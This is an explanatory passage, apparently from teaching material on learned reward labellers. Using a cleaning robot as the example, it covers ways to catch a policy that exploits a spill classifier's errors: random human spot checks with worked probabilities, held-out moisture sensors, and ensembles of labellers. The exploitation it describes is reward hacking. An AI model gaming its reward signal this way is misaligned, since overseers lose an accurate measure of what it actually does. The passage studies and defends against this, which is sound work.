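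If training has to use the learned labeller, people can check a sample of the robot's recent steps. Suppose they check whether the floor was wet at 300 random steps that have no `spill` label. The original log has five missed spill steps in 100,000, so they have about a 1.5% chance of finding one. If the robot drives through the skylight puddle once in every 100 steps, the chance is 95%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a mistake that the policy exploits heavily, but they usually miss rare ones. The designer can retrain the labeller on these mistakes, but the next policy may exploit others, so the checks have to continue.

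A separate sensor can check the labels automatically. For example, a few robots could carry moisture sensors whose readings go into the log but not into the training cost. If the camera's recorded cost falls while the moisture readings stay the same, the policy is probably exploiting the camera's errors. This works only if nobody uses the moisture readings to train or select policies, because that would favor policies that exploit the moisture sensors' errors too.

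Another option is to use several labellers and record a spill if any of them reports one. With three independent labellers that each miss 5% of spills, all three would miss only about one spill in 8,000. But classifiers that share a camera will probably all fail under the skylight. Combining three independent labellers also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3%, so a robot that never enters a spill would have a recorded cost of about 3 per episode instead of 1.
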